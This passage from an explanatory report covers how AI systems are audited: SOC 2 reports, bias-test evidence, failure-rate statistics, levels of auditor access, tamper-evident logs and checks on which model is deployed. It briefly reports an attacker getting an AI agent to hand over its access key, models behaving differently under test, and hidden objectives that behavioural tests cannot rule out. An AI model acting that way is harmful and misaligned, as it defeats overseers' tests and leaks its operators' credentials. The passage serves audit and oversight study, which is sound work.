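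METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a Type 1 report and later described two security incidents, so the report can be compared with the incidents. In the *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the auditor concludes that the controls on METR's evaluation platform were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The audit did not cover Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform, or developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

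In March 2026 an attacker found an application that a METR researcher had put on a personal cloud server, and whose login had been silently disabled by a fault. The attacker asked an AI agent running there for its access key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information. The incident does not contradict the auditor's opinion, which covered the design of controls for a different system at an earlier date. But a customer would have been wrong to take the auditor's report to mean that METR was secure.

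The second incident shows that a sensible rule can fail in practice. METR required output from unreleased AI models to be kept apart from less sensitive data. In May 2026 an outside researcher reported a bug that could have exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results, and the database turned out to contain some of the unreleased models' output by mistake. METR believes nobody exploited the bug. An auditor could not have learned from the rule alone that someone had put data in the wrong place.

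### A policy that every update gets a bias test

Suppose the CV-ranking company has a written policy that staff test every model update for bias before release. An auditor deciding what would prove that the policy works could rank the evidence using *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Under this standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. The standard governs financial audits, but its ranking of evidence can be applied to other subjects.

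The standard also limits what an auditor can conclude from particular methods. As with reasonable assurance, asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. Watching them perform it shows only that they did so on that occasion, and they may have done so because they were being watched. Inspecting records can cover a longer period. Reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again, provides better evidence still. Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not make up for its poor quality, so 50 screenshots chosen by the company may add little to the first.

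Applied to the bias-testing policy, this gives the following list.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | A dated, approved policy that names the person responsible | Whether the test could detect bias |
| Is it well designed? | A definition of "update" that includes the supplier's changes; a metric, threshold and test CVs fixed in advance; software that blocks a release without a pass; a trial in which the test catches a deliberately biased version | Whether staff run the test every time |
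| Did it operate all year? | A complete list of updates; for each one, a test report that names the version and predates the release; records of what happened after a failure; the auditor's own rerun of some tests | Whether the tool treats real applicants fairly |

Auditors can easily overlook the need for a complete list of updates. Suppose the release log and the supplier's change notices show 23 updates for the year, but the company provides only 19 test reports, all of them passes. An auditor who relies on the reports alone would count 19 tests out of 19 and miss the four updates that have no report. Two of the reports are also dated after the release, so the control operated 17 times out of 23. This is why the PCAOB requires auditors to test whether information from the company is complete and accurate, or to test the company's controls over that information.

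Even the longer list may leave out changes that the supplier never announced. The auditor could ask the supplier for a list of versions and dates, which would be stronger evidence than the company's own list. If the supplier does not answer, the auditor can conclude only that the company tested the updates it knew about. How many tests to rerun is a sampling question, which also arises with outcome tests.

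Even with a perfect score of 23 out of 23, the tool could still be unfair. The test CVs might all come from software engineers while most customers hire nurses, or the company might have set a threshold that almost any tool would pass. The auditor should catch both faults when examining the design, but will miss them if they skip that step and go straight to counting signed test reports.

### What companies can produce when an auditor asks

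The evidence in the last row of that table is hard to obtain, even in companies that want to comply. Wang and Groth interviewed 14 practitioners between April and December 2025, ten of them mainly in technical roles and four in legal and compliance roles at audit firms. They asked about hypothetical situations, including a request to prepare for an audit. The practitioners could offer accuracy checks, examples of bias tests and a basic account of where the data came from, but many admitted they would struggle to produce the full documentation that EU data protection law or the AI Act requires. One data engineer could show "what we tested last month" but not what had happened at every step of the pipeline, the chain of operations that turns raw data into a working model.

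The history was missing partly because no one was responsible for it. A data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing one dataset's history would mean going through five teams and seven tools. Version-tracking software recorded what had changed but not why. Teams usually described their data and models after the fact, and the descriptions soon went out of date. One data engineer's team diagrammed data flows only when something went wrong. A compliance specialist said that once lawyers had approved an initial design, teams assumed they could do as they liked until the next major review. That approval would be almost useless to an auditor checking how the system had operated over time.

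A document written afterwards can still be accurate. The bank's data scientist spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained technical work in plain language, and it may well have been correct. But it was a summary written for the reader, and an auditor would have to check it against the test logs and code.

The study is small and cannot show how common these gaps are. Wang and Groth recruited participants through professional contacts and events, and most worked for large companies. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and had no access to internal systems. A company of 12 people would have fewer teams to get information from, but also fewer people with time to document their work.

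### The Delve allegations and copied reports

This section has so far assumed that staff are honest. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that Delve, an American start-up that sells software for automating compliance work, produced fake evidence and generated auditors' conclusions for firms that approved reports without proper checks. The writer also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients that they were fully compliant. DeepDelver was a former client, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

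Delve's founders denied the allegations on 3 April, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, a step one founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients announced they were moving to rival platforms, and that Delve attributed the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. The accusations come from an anonymous source and Delve disputes them, so they do not establish that any particular report was false.

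The reply about templates is partly reasonable. Two small software companies on the same cloud service will have much the same password policy, so they can describe it in the same words. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the auditor's own work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC reports, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a firm's examinations fail to meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's own risks.

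Accountants were complaining about this before the accusations against Delve. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, one examiner described reports from high-volume firms that were identical except for the client's logo. The article also warned that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on the client's word. These examiners compete with the cheaper firms and have an interest in criticizing them, but the AICPA was concerned enough to change how it checks firms' work. It now tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, they may compare about five from different partners in the firm.

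A customer can rarely compare an auditor's reports on different companies, because the customer receives one report, about one supplier, and the auditor restricts who may use it. That report may show no sign that the auditor gave other companies the same text. The customer can at least check whether the described tests fit the product, and ask how long the examination took and who carried it out.

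### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Companies also present management certificates as evidence about their AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Before certifying a system, an outside body examines the documents and then audits whether the organisation follows them. The certifier returns for periodic audits.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems (ISO, 2025). It is meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability, according to IEC (2025), ISO's partner organisation for electrical and electronic standards. An experienced auditor of factory quality systems may not know what a bias test should look like. The market for these certificates is also new, so the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*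 (2025), includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' personnel.

Even a more competent certifier would be certifying the organisation rather than its AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on the difference in selection rates between women and men. The organisation sets its own objectives, and the certifier checks whether it has a working system for pursuing them. The CV-ranking company could in principle hold a valid certificate while its tool failed the 80% rule, provided it had recorded the failure and was dealing with it under its own procedure. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, companies may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that could suggest the product itself conforms.

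Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread through British public and business life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were meant to control, which Power called "the control of control". Organisations responded by making themselves auditable, building the records and procedures that auditors knew how to check. The audits could then reassure outsiders whether or not the work had improved, and when an audit failed, people tended to ask for more auditing.

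Several of Wang and Groth's interviewees fit this description, especially those who dealt with data quality mainly when an audit was coming. The ISO 14001 result fits less well, because facilities with a certified management system cut their emissions more. Power interprets how auditing developed and does not measure its average effect on outcomes, so his argument and the ISO 14001 result can both be right. Certification may make companies somewhat better on average, even if a customer can learn very little from a certificate about a particular product.

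### What documents can show and tests cannot

Many legal requirements are for the documents themselves, so the argument set out at the start is unnecessary for them. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires written policies, and an auditor who finds none has found a breach, however the tool behaves. Documents are indirect evidence only when the requirement concerns the system's behaviour.

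Even then, process documentation can reveal what nobody tested. Suppose the CV-ranking company's list of risks names sex, age and disability, but its reports contain results only for sex. Those results, however good, would not show that the company never tested for age or disability. An outsider could test for age too, but only if they thought of it. The company's list of risks, its abandoned plans and the complaints it received are often the quickest way to learn what to look for.

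If the company's policy requires a report for every update and there is none for March, the gap is good evidence of a breach, since staff who had done the work would normally have produced a report. Nineteen tidy reports are much weaker evidence of fairness, for the reasons above. Auditors can therefore rely on process documents more safely when they count against the company. However, an honest company with patchy records may look worse than one that filled in its forms just before the audit, unless the auditor can date each record.

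The strongest argument for process evidence is that it can reveal risks of rare harms that tests would miss. Suppose a fault makes the tool discard CVs when a name contains an unusual character, which happens once in every 100,000 CVs. A test on 2,000 CVs would almost certainly miss the fault. An auditor reading the design documents might notice that no one had considered how the software handles such names, or that the tool has no alarm for CVs that disappear. Process evidence is also useful for events that no one can responsibly stage, such as a leak of applicants' data. The auditor can examine who would receive the alert, whether they have rehearsed the response and what happened after the last near miss.

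When a harm is very rare, years without an incident are weak evidence that the safeguards work. The auditor therefore has to assume that sound processes reduce flaws, with few results from the tool itself to check that assumption against.

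## What testing a system's outcomes can and cannot prove

An auditor who tests a tool's outputs does not have to assume that the tool is fair because it is well managed. But an auditor cannot directly test for the "appropriate level of accuracy" that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The auditor first has to choose a measurable property, a threshold, a population of test cases and a procedure for running and scoring them.

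### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

The Commission's request to the standards bodies describes accuracy in the Act as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that this is not the same as the percentage of correct answers. The provider has to justify its choice of metric, and that choice can matter a great deal. One skin cancer app was claimed to be 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

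The CV-ranking tool has the same problem. Suppose experienced recruiters read 1,000 CVs for a vacancy and mark 50 applicants, 30 men and 20 women, as qualified. The tool ranks the same CVs, and the auditor treats the top 200 as the shortlist. The shortlist includes 40 of the qualified applicants, 27 men and 13 women.

| Property | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs on the correct side of the cut | 90% | 83% | Fail |
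| Qualified applicants who reach the shortlist (recall) | 75% | 80% | Pass |
| Shortlisted applicants who are qualified (precision) | 10%, twice the rate from a random order | 20% | Pass |
| Recall for each sex | 75% for both | 90% for men, 65% for women | Fail |
| Recall compared with a recruiter who skims the CVs | 85%, the recruiter's score | 80% | Fail |

The first test is bad because a tool that shortlisted nobody would score 95% and pass. An auditor could defend any of the other four. An employer who wants to avoid reading unsuitable CVs will care most about precision, and a qualified applicant will care about recall. The F1 score, which is commonly used to combine the two, is 0.32 here. It would also be 0.32 if the tool found only 20% of the qualified applicants but 80% of its shortlist was qualified. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately.

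The right threshold depends on how people use the system. An AI system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists, they argue, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. Missing a fifth of the qualified applicants is much worse if recruiters never look below the shortlist than if they read every CV and use the ranking only to decide which to read first.

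*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for robustness that would also work for recall. The required score is the higher of a floor taken from a published benchmark or standard and the level the provider claimed minus a declared tolerance. If the company claimed 80%, allowed a drop of five points and faced a floor of 70%, the tool would have to reach 75%. The formula holds a provider to its claim, but without an agreed floor the company could claim 50% and pass easily. The planned European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, may not set a floor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to focus on procedure and leave the hard judgements to providers.

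The test CVs should resemble those the tool will meet in use, including combinations such as older women from an ethnic minority. Balancing a test set on sex, age and ethnicity together takes a lot of data, so developers often balance each one separately and end up with very few people in some combinations. Results for small groups are imprecise. If the tool shortlists 13 of 20 qualified women, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 41% to 85%, which does not establish whether recall for women meets a 75% minimum. Before anyone sees the result, the criterion should therefore specify whether the company must show that recall is at least 75% or the auditor must show that it is lower.

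### How much a clean run proves

Some requirements amount to a claim that a failure almost never happens, for example that the tool does not lose CVs. Suppose the auditor runs *n* CVs through the tool and none disappears. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

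(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use the formula when their sample has more than 30 patients.

The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 29,956. A test on 2,000 CVs without a failure rules out rates above 0.15%, or 1 in 667. A fault that affects one CV in 100,000 would go undetected in 98% of tests of that size. Running 30,000 CVs through the tool may be affordable, and software can count the ones that disappear. But if the failure is an unreasonable score,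 someone may have to read each CV to recognise it.

Kaur uses this arithmetic to answer critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 trials without a failure, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 95% chance, so a clean run is almost no evidence against that rate. Even a run with one failure in 520 trials favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures. But if a requirement says that something must never happen, one confirmed failure is enough to show a breach.

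For rare faults, a better-targeted test is usually more useful than a larger one. Kaur imagines a procedure that triggers the harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and in 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. When the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000, one attempt that doesn't trigger the harm is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm. The percentages are illustrative, and a real auditor would have to estimate them, partly by trying the procedure on a model known to have the fault. The same principle applies to CVs that disappear because of an unusual character in a name, where testing 50 CVs with such names could be more informative than testing 30,000 typical ones.

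### The same limit for inspected records

The formula also applies to documents. Suppose the company's policy requires a second employee to approve the scoring instructions for each vacancy, and customers posted 5,000 vacancies last year. The auditor inspects 25 approval records at random and finds no exceptions. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 12% for the share of vacancies without approval, a slight overestimate for so small a sample. The exact limit is 11.3%, as in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's guide to audit sampling. If about 565 vacancies had gone without approval, the auditor would still have had a 5% chance of finding no exceptions.

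If one of the 25 records had lacked an approval, the limit would have been 17.7%. It takes 60 clean records to bring the limit below 5%, and about 300 to bring it to 1%. These figures assume a large population. If the company made only 23 model updates in a year, the auditor can check them all, which eliminates sampling error.

### Dependent trials and unrepresentative cases

The auditor might create the 30,000 test CVs by writing 25 versions of each of 1,200 real ones. If the tool handles one version properly, it will probably handle the other 24 too, so the test provides less information than 30,000 independent CVs would. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same CV. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the sample is equivalent to about 8,800 independent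 CVs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate when the test finds no failures.

The failure rate also depends on what the auditor counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which matters more to users.

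Unrepresentative test cases are a worse problem, because adding more cases of the same kind does not help. A test with no failures establishes an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of case the auditor sampled. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking those cases to real ones, the test establishes no limit on the failure rate in use, since every failure could come from cases the test left out. Kaur also compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may still represent the deliberate attacks they were designed to imitate.

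Even a representative set of test CVs can go out of date. The company may win its first hospital customer, applicants may learn to write for the tool, or the supplier may replace the model. AI models may also behave differently during tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

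### Levels of access

What an auditor can establish by testing also depends on the access the company or its supplier allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the categories of access that later work has mostly followed.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (queries only) | Submit CVs and compare the scores | How the tool treats the cases tried |
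| Grey-box (some internals) | See the probabilities behind an output, or part of the model's internal activity | More precise estimates, and some weaknesses that queries miss |
| White-box (all internals) | Examine the model's parameters, trace its computations and retrain it | What information the model represents, and whether it has dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box (data, code, records and help from staff) | Study the training data and internal tests, and question the developers | Where a fault came from, and what nobody tested |

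When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on queries. They argued that there are too many possible inputs for queries to cover, and that a system may pass simple discrimination tests even though its internal reasoning is biased. White-box access would allow a further test of the postcode rule in Section 1. An auditor could train a classifier to guess applicants' ethnicity from the model's internal activity. If no classifier did better than chance, that would be good evidence that the model was not using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. If one did, the auditor would know that the internal activity contained information about ethnicity, but not whether that information affected the score.

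*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Auditors may still want more access for harder questions. But they can compare the scores of paired CVs using only queries, and seeing the model's parameters would add little.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a company that builds on someone else's model, such as the CV-ranking company, as having grey-box access. Casper and colleagues use that term for partial access to a model's internals, so a reader who sees "grey-box audit" in a report should check which meaning the auditor intended.

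Charnock and colleagues, who study tests for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, count information and time as part of an evaluator's access. They propose three levels, from querying the model with minimal information to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a short period, evaluators can find obvious problems but seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may change the model before release.

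Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Such arrangements remain rare. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that access to internals, training data and internal test results was still highly limited, and that outside access depended in practice on the developer's discretion. Auditors should at least state what access they had, because a finding of no problems is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after a month with the model's internals and developers.

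### The claim that behavioural tests cannot support some laws

In the May 2026 position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI rules increasingly rely on evidence that outsiders cannot check. For each law or guideline, they estimate what access its accepted evidence requires. They compare this with the access that four evaluation organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and call the difference the audit gap. They rate the gap green if evaluators have enough access, amber if a controlled-access arrangement could close it, and red if the necessary access is not available at scale.

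Of the seven main cases, only California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, is rated red. Five are amber: the AI Act's Article 55 (on the most powerful general-purpose models), South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's AI guidelines, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the OECD's 2019 recommendation. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, is green for properties such as bias and robustness and amber for hidden objectives. Most of the 21 entries in a longer inventory are also amber.

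Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are adequate for measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability. They object to using these tests to support claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective. A model that concealed an objective during testing would produce the same test results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to separate the two kinds of claim, and developers to voluntarily provide evidence from inside their models. This would include probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for a concept in a model's internal activity.

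The central inference is sound. The 3/*n* limit assumes that the trials represent the model's behaviour in use. Adding trials does not help if the model conceals something only during tests. An auditor need not worry about this when calculating selection rates from the CV-ranking tool's real results.

The grading is less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu give SB 53, South Korea's act and Article 55 the same access code, for behavioural tests plus documentation, but grade SB 53 red and the other two amber. They explain that such evidence cannot verify the safety claims behind SB 53. This explanation compares the evidence with the claims, but they define the audit gap by comparing two levels of access. They also rank documentation below partial access to internals on a single scale, though Casper and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of access. They checked only four of the 21 entries against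 the primary texts, and they refer to four red entries although their inventory has three.

Their grading also leaves out legal powers. They grade the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems red, although those rules allow notified bodies to obtain a model's parameters as a last resort, a power not yet used. The grades are better read as a rough picture of usual access than as a measure of what the law permits.

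The laws may not require the proof that Seth and Sankarapu find missing. By their own account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report critical incidents and how they assessed catastrophic risks. They think the law assumes, rather than explicitly requires, the absence of hidden objectives. An auditor could establish whether a developer made and published its assessment without settling whether the model was safe. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that regulators may have chosen accountable processes deliberately, but answer that those processes don't provide all that is promised in the legal texts. This is a sound objection to presenting compliance as proof of safety, but not to an audit that judges only whether a developer did what the law requires.

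Another reply is that developers can use permissions and monitoring to limit what a model can do, so that it causes little harm whatever its objectives. An auditor could then test those safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu consider this useful but say that laws often concern the model itself. If a regulator mainly wants to prevent harm, it may be better to audit the safeguards than the model, provided the tests are realistic.

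It is also unclear whether evidence from inside the model would be much better. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would give an auditor about 100 false alarms for every real case. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural tests, and propose a pilot in which three kinds of internal evidence would have to agree. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. This advice seems right and does not depend on the colour grades.

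### Testing before release and checking results in use

Testing before release can prevent harm, and it gives the auditor control over the comparison. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's first name, a consistent difference in their scores must come from the name. Among real applicants, women and men may have different experience and apply for different jobs, so a gap in selection rates, which New York City's impact ratio measures, can have several causes. But testing before release relies on a guess about future applicants and usually leaves out what recruiters do with the scores. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, lists laboratory-only evaluation and a lack of live monitoring among common shortcomings.

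Records from use cover the actual applicants, the actual recruiters and whatever version of the model was running. Outsiders can also contribute evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. But many outcomes are missing from records of use, and not at random. If recruiters interview only people from the shortlist, nobody learns how many of the others were qualified, and the auditor cannot calculate recall. The employer could estimate that number by having a recruiter read a random 100 of the 800 CVs below the cut. Even if none of the 100 applicants was qualified, the upper confidence limit on the qualified share would be about 3%, so some two dozen of the 800 could still be qualified.

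The employer also holds much of the necessary data and may be reluctant to hand over applicants' records because they are personal data. The legal limits on processing ethnicity data apply here too. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, includes a proposal called structured transparency, in which auditors ask specific questions instead of receiving all the underlying data. NTIA lists it as a way to reduce audit costs, but it can also protect applicants. For example, an auditor could ask how many women and men were shortlisted in March without seeing their CVs.

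An auditor who has only the totals cannot tell whether the employer left out some vacancies or recorded people's sex wrongly. Totals can also identify people in small groups. If only one woman over 60 applied, the shortlisting rate for that group reveals her result, so the employer may have to withhold the rate. The auditor can ask for totals across several months or employers instead, but those figures may combine results from different versions of the tool.

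## Records that outsiders can check

The CV-ranking company writes the logs that an auditor would use to check it. Suppose a rejected applicant complains in May and the auditor asks for the log entries from March. Before handing them over, an employee could change a score, leave out an awkward entry, or write a missing one and date it March. An ordinary database may show no trace of this, because whoever administers it can usually change its contents.

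### What a record must contain

To reconstruct one decision, an auditor needs much more than the score.

| Item | What the company would store for one CV |
|---|---|
| Input | The CV, the job advertisement and the full text sent to the model |
| Output | The model's reply, the score and the CV's position in the recruiter's list |
| Versions | The supplier's model version, and the versions of the company's instructions and software |
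| Settings | Those that control how much the model's replies vary |
| Time | When the tool sent the request and received the reply |
| Human action | Who opened, rejected or promoted the CV, and when |
| Link | An identifier shared by all these entries |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends storing most of these items, along with who approved each change to the system and why. According to the paper, companies often have this information but scatter it across configuration files, development tools and emails. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the software security organisation OWASP wants logs of actions approved by a person to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

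The full text sent to the model, which the tool assembles separately for each CV, is easy to overlook. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* includes such text among the evidence that exists only briefly and that companies rarely keep. The company's template would not show whether the software cut off the last page of a long CV. The auditor needs the shared identifier to match the scores to the recruiter's actions, which may be recorded in the employer's own system.

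### Why a rerun may give a different score

An auditor with all these items may still rerun a CV and get a different score from the logged one. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software usually picks one partly at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that this choice is often repeatable if the model, the input, the settings and the state of the random number generator are all fixed. But customers of a hosted model cannot control everything else that affects the result.

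Rerunning a model on the same input can produce a different output, partly because the supplier processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different replies, according to a forum summary of its work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Reruns are therefore least reliable when the model gives two possible scores similar probabilities, and the difference between those scores could decide whether an applicant makes the shortlist.

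Exact repetition is possible, but it slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model by changing how the hardware does the arithmetic, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%. The CV-ranking company would need its supplier to make this change and to keep old versions of the model available.

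A single rerun that gives a different score is weak evidence that someone falsified the log. The auditor can learn more by having the system score the CV 100 times. If the log shows a score of 62 and the reruns range from 58 to 66, the entry is plausible. If every rerun scores above 80, either the entry is wrong or something in the system has changed.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A hash function turns a file or log entry of any length into a short fingerprint. Fingerprints from the widely used SHA-256 function have 64 characters. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

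| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:14: CV 4471 scored 62 | 0000 | a3f9 |
| 2 | 3 March, 09:15: CV 4472 scored 58 | a3f9 | 5d20 |
| 3 | 3 March, 10:02: recruiter rejects CV 4472 | 5d20 | e81b |

Suppose an employee wants the rejection to look better founded and changes the second score from 58 to 31.

1. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets 90c4, which does not match the stored 5d20.
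2. If the employee replaces 5d20 with 90c4, entry 2 passes the check. Entry 3 still gives 5d20 as the previous fingerprint, so the chain breaks there.
3. If the employee corrects that too and recalculates the fingerprint of entry 3, it becomes 17fa. The whole chain now passes.

A short program could do the same for millions of entries. If only the company holds the chain, it will expose a careless edit, but the company can rebuild the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

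The company can remedy this by giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If it sent e81b to a timestamping service on the evening of 3 March, the auditor can see that the rebuilt chain ends in 17fa instead. A customer could also hold the fingerprint, or the company could publish it, since nobody can read the applicants' details from it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, has a function that supplies the latest fingerprint for this purpose.

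An outside copy also reveals missing entries at the end of the log. Recalculating the chain does not reveal them, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain, as entries 1 and 2 do without entry 3. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can detect truncation by recalculating the chain, but this does not work when someone deletes only the last entries. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for screen sharing, has this weakness, as its documentation states.

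The interval between fingerprints also matters. A company that sends its fingerprint at midnight can rewrite the day's entries until then. After midnight, the auditor can tell if the company alters them or adds a backdated one.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

The version name in a log does not prove which model produced a score. The company may have deployed the wrong version by mistake. Researchers have also studied the possibility that a company shows auditors a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. Auditors can look for technical evidence of a model's identity in three ways.

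An auditor can check whether a company is using the model that was tested by comparing fingerprints of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor fingerprints the tested file and later does the same with a file from the company's servers. A match shows that the files are identical. This check takes very little computation, less than the alternatives, and the technology is mature, but the auditor has to trust the company that the second file is the one used to serve customers. A mismatch may also have an innocent explanation, because compressing a model to reduce its running costs changes the fingerprint.

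Secure hardware can connect the fingerprint to the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) does this with a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read or change.

1. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software in the protected area. The auditor and the model's developer check the signature.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material.
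3. The software runs the tests and publishes the result with fingerprints of the model and the tests.
4. When a customer later uses the model in a protected area, the software checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one and stops if it does not. Each answer comes with its own attestation.

This shows that the audited model produced a particular answer, provided that the hardware maker is trustworthy and nobody has broken the protection. Researchers have found several attacks on such hardware. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for ordinary use on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think that suitable graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times. They tested only a small model in compressed form, so the method is still far from routine use with the largest models. An attestation covers only the answer it comes with.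 A company could send other customers' requests to an unprotected server, and those customers would notice only if they checked for attestations.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and it avoids the need to trust a hardware maker. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof. The auditor must trust the mathematics and the software, and must confirm that the commitment is to the audited model. Otherwise, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) warns, a valid proof may not show that the declared model ran.

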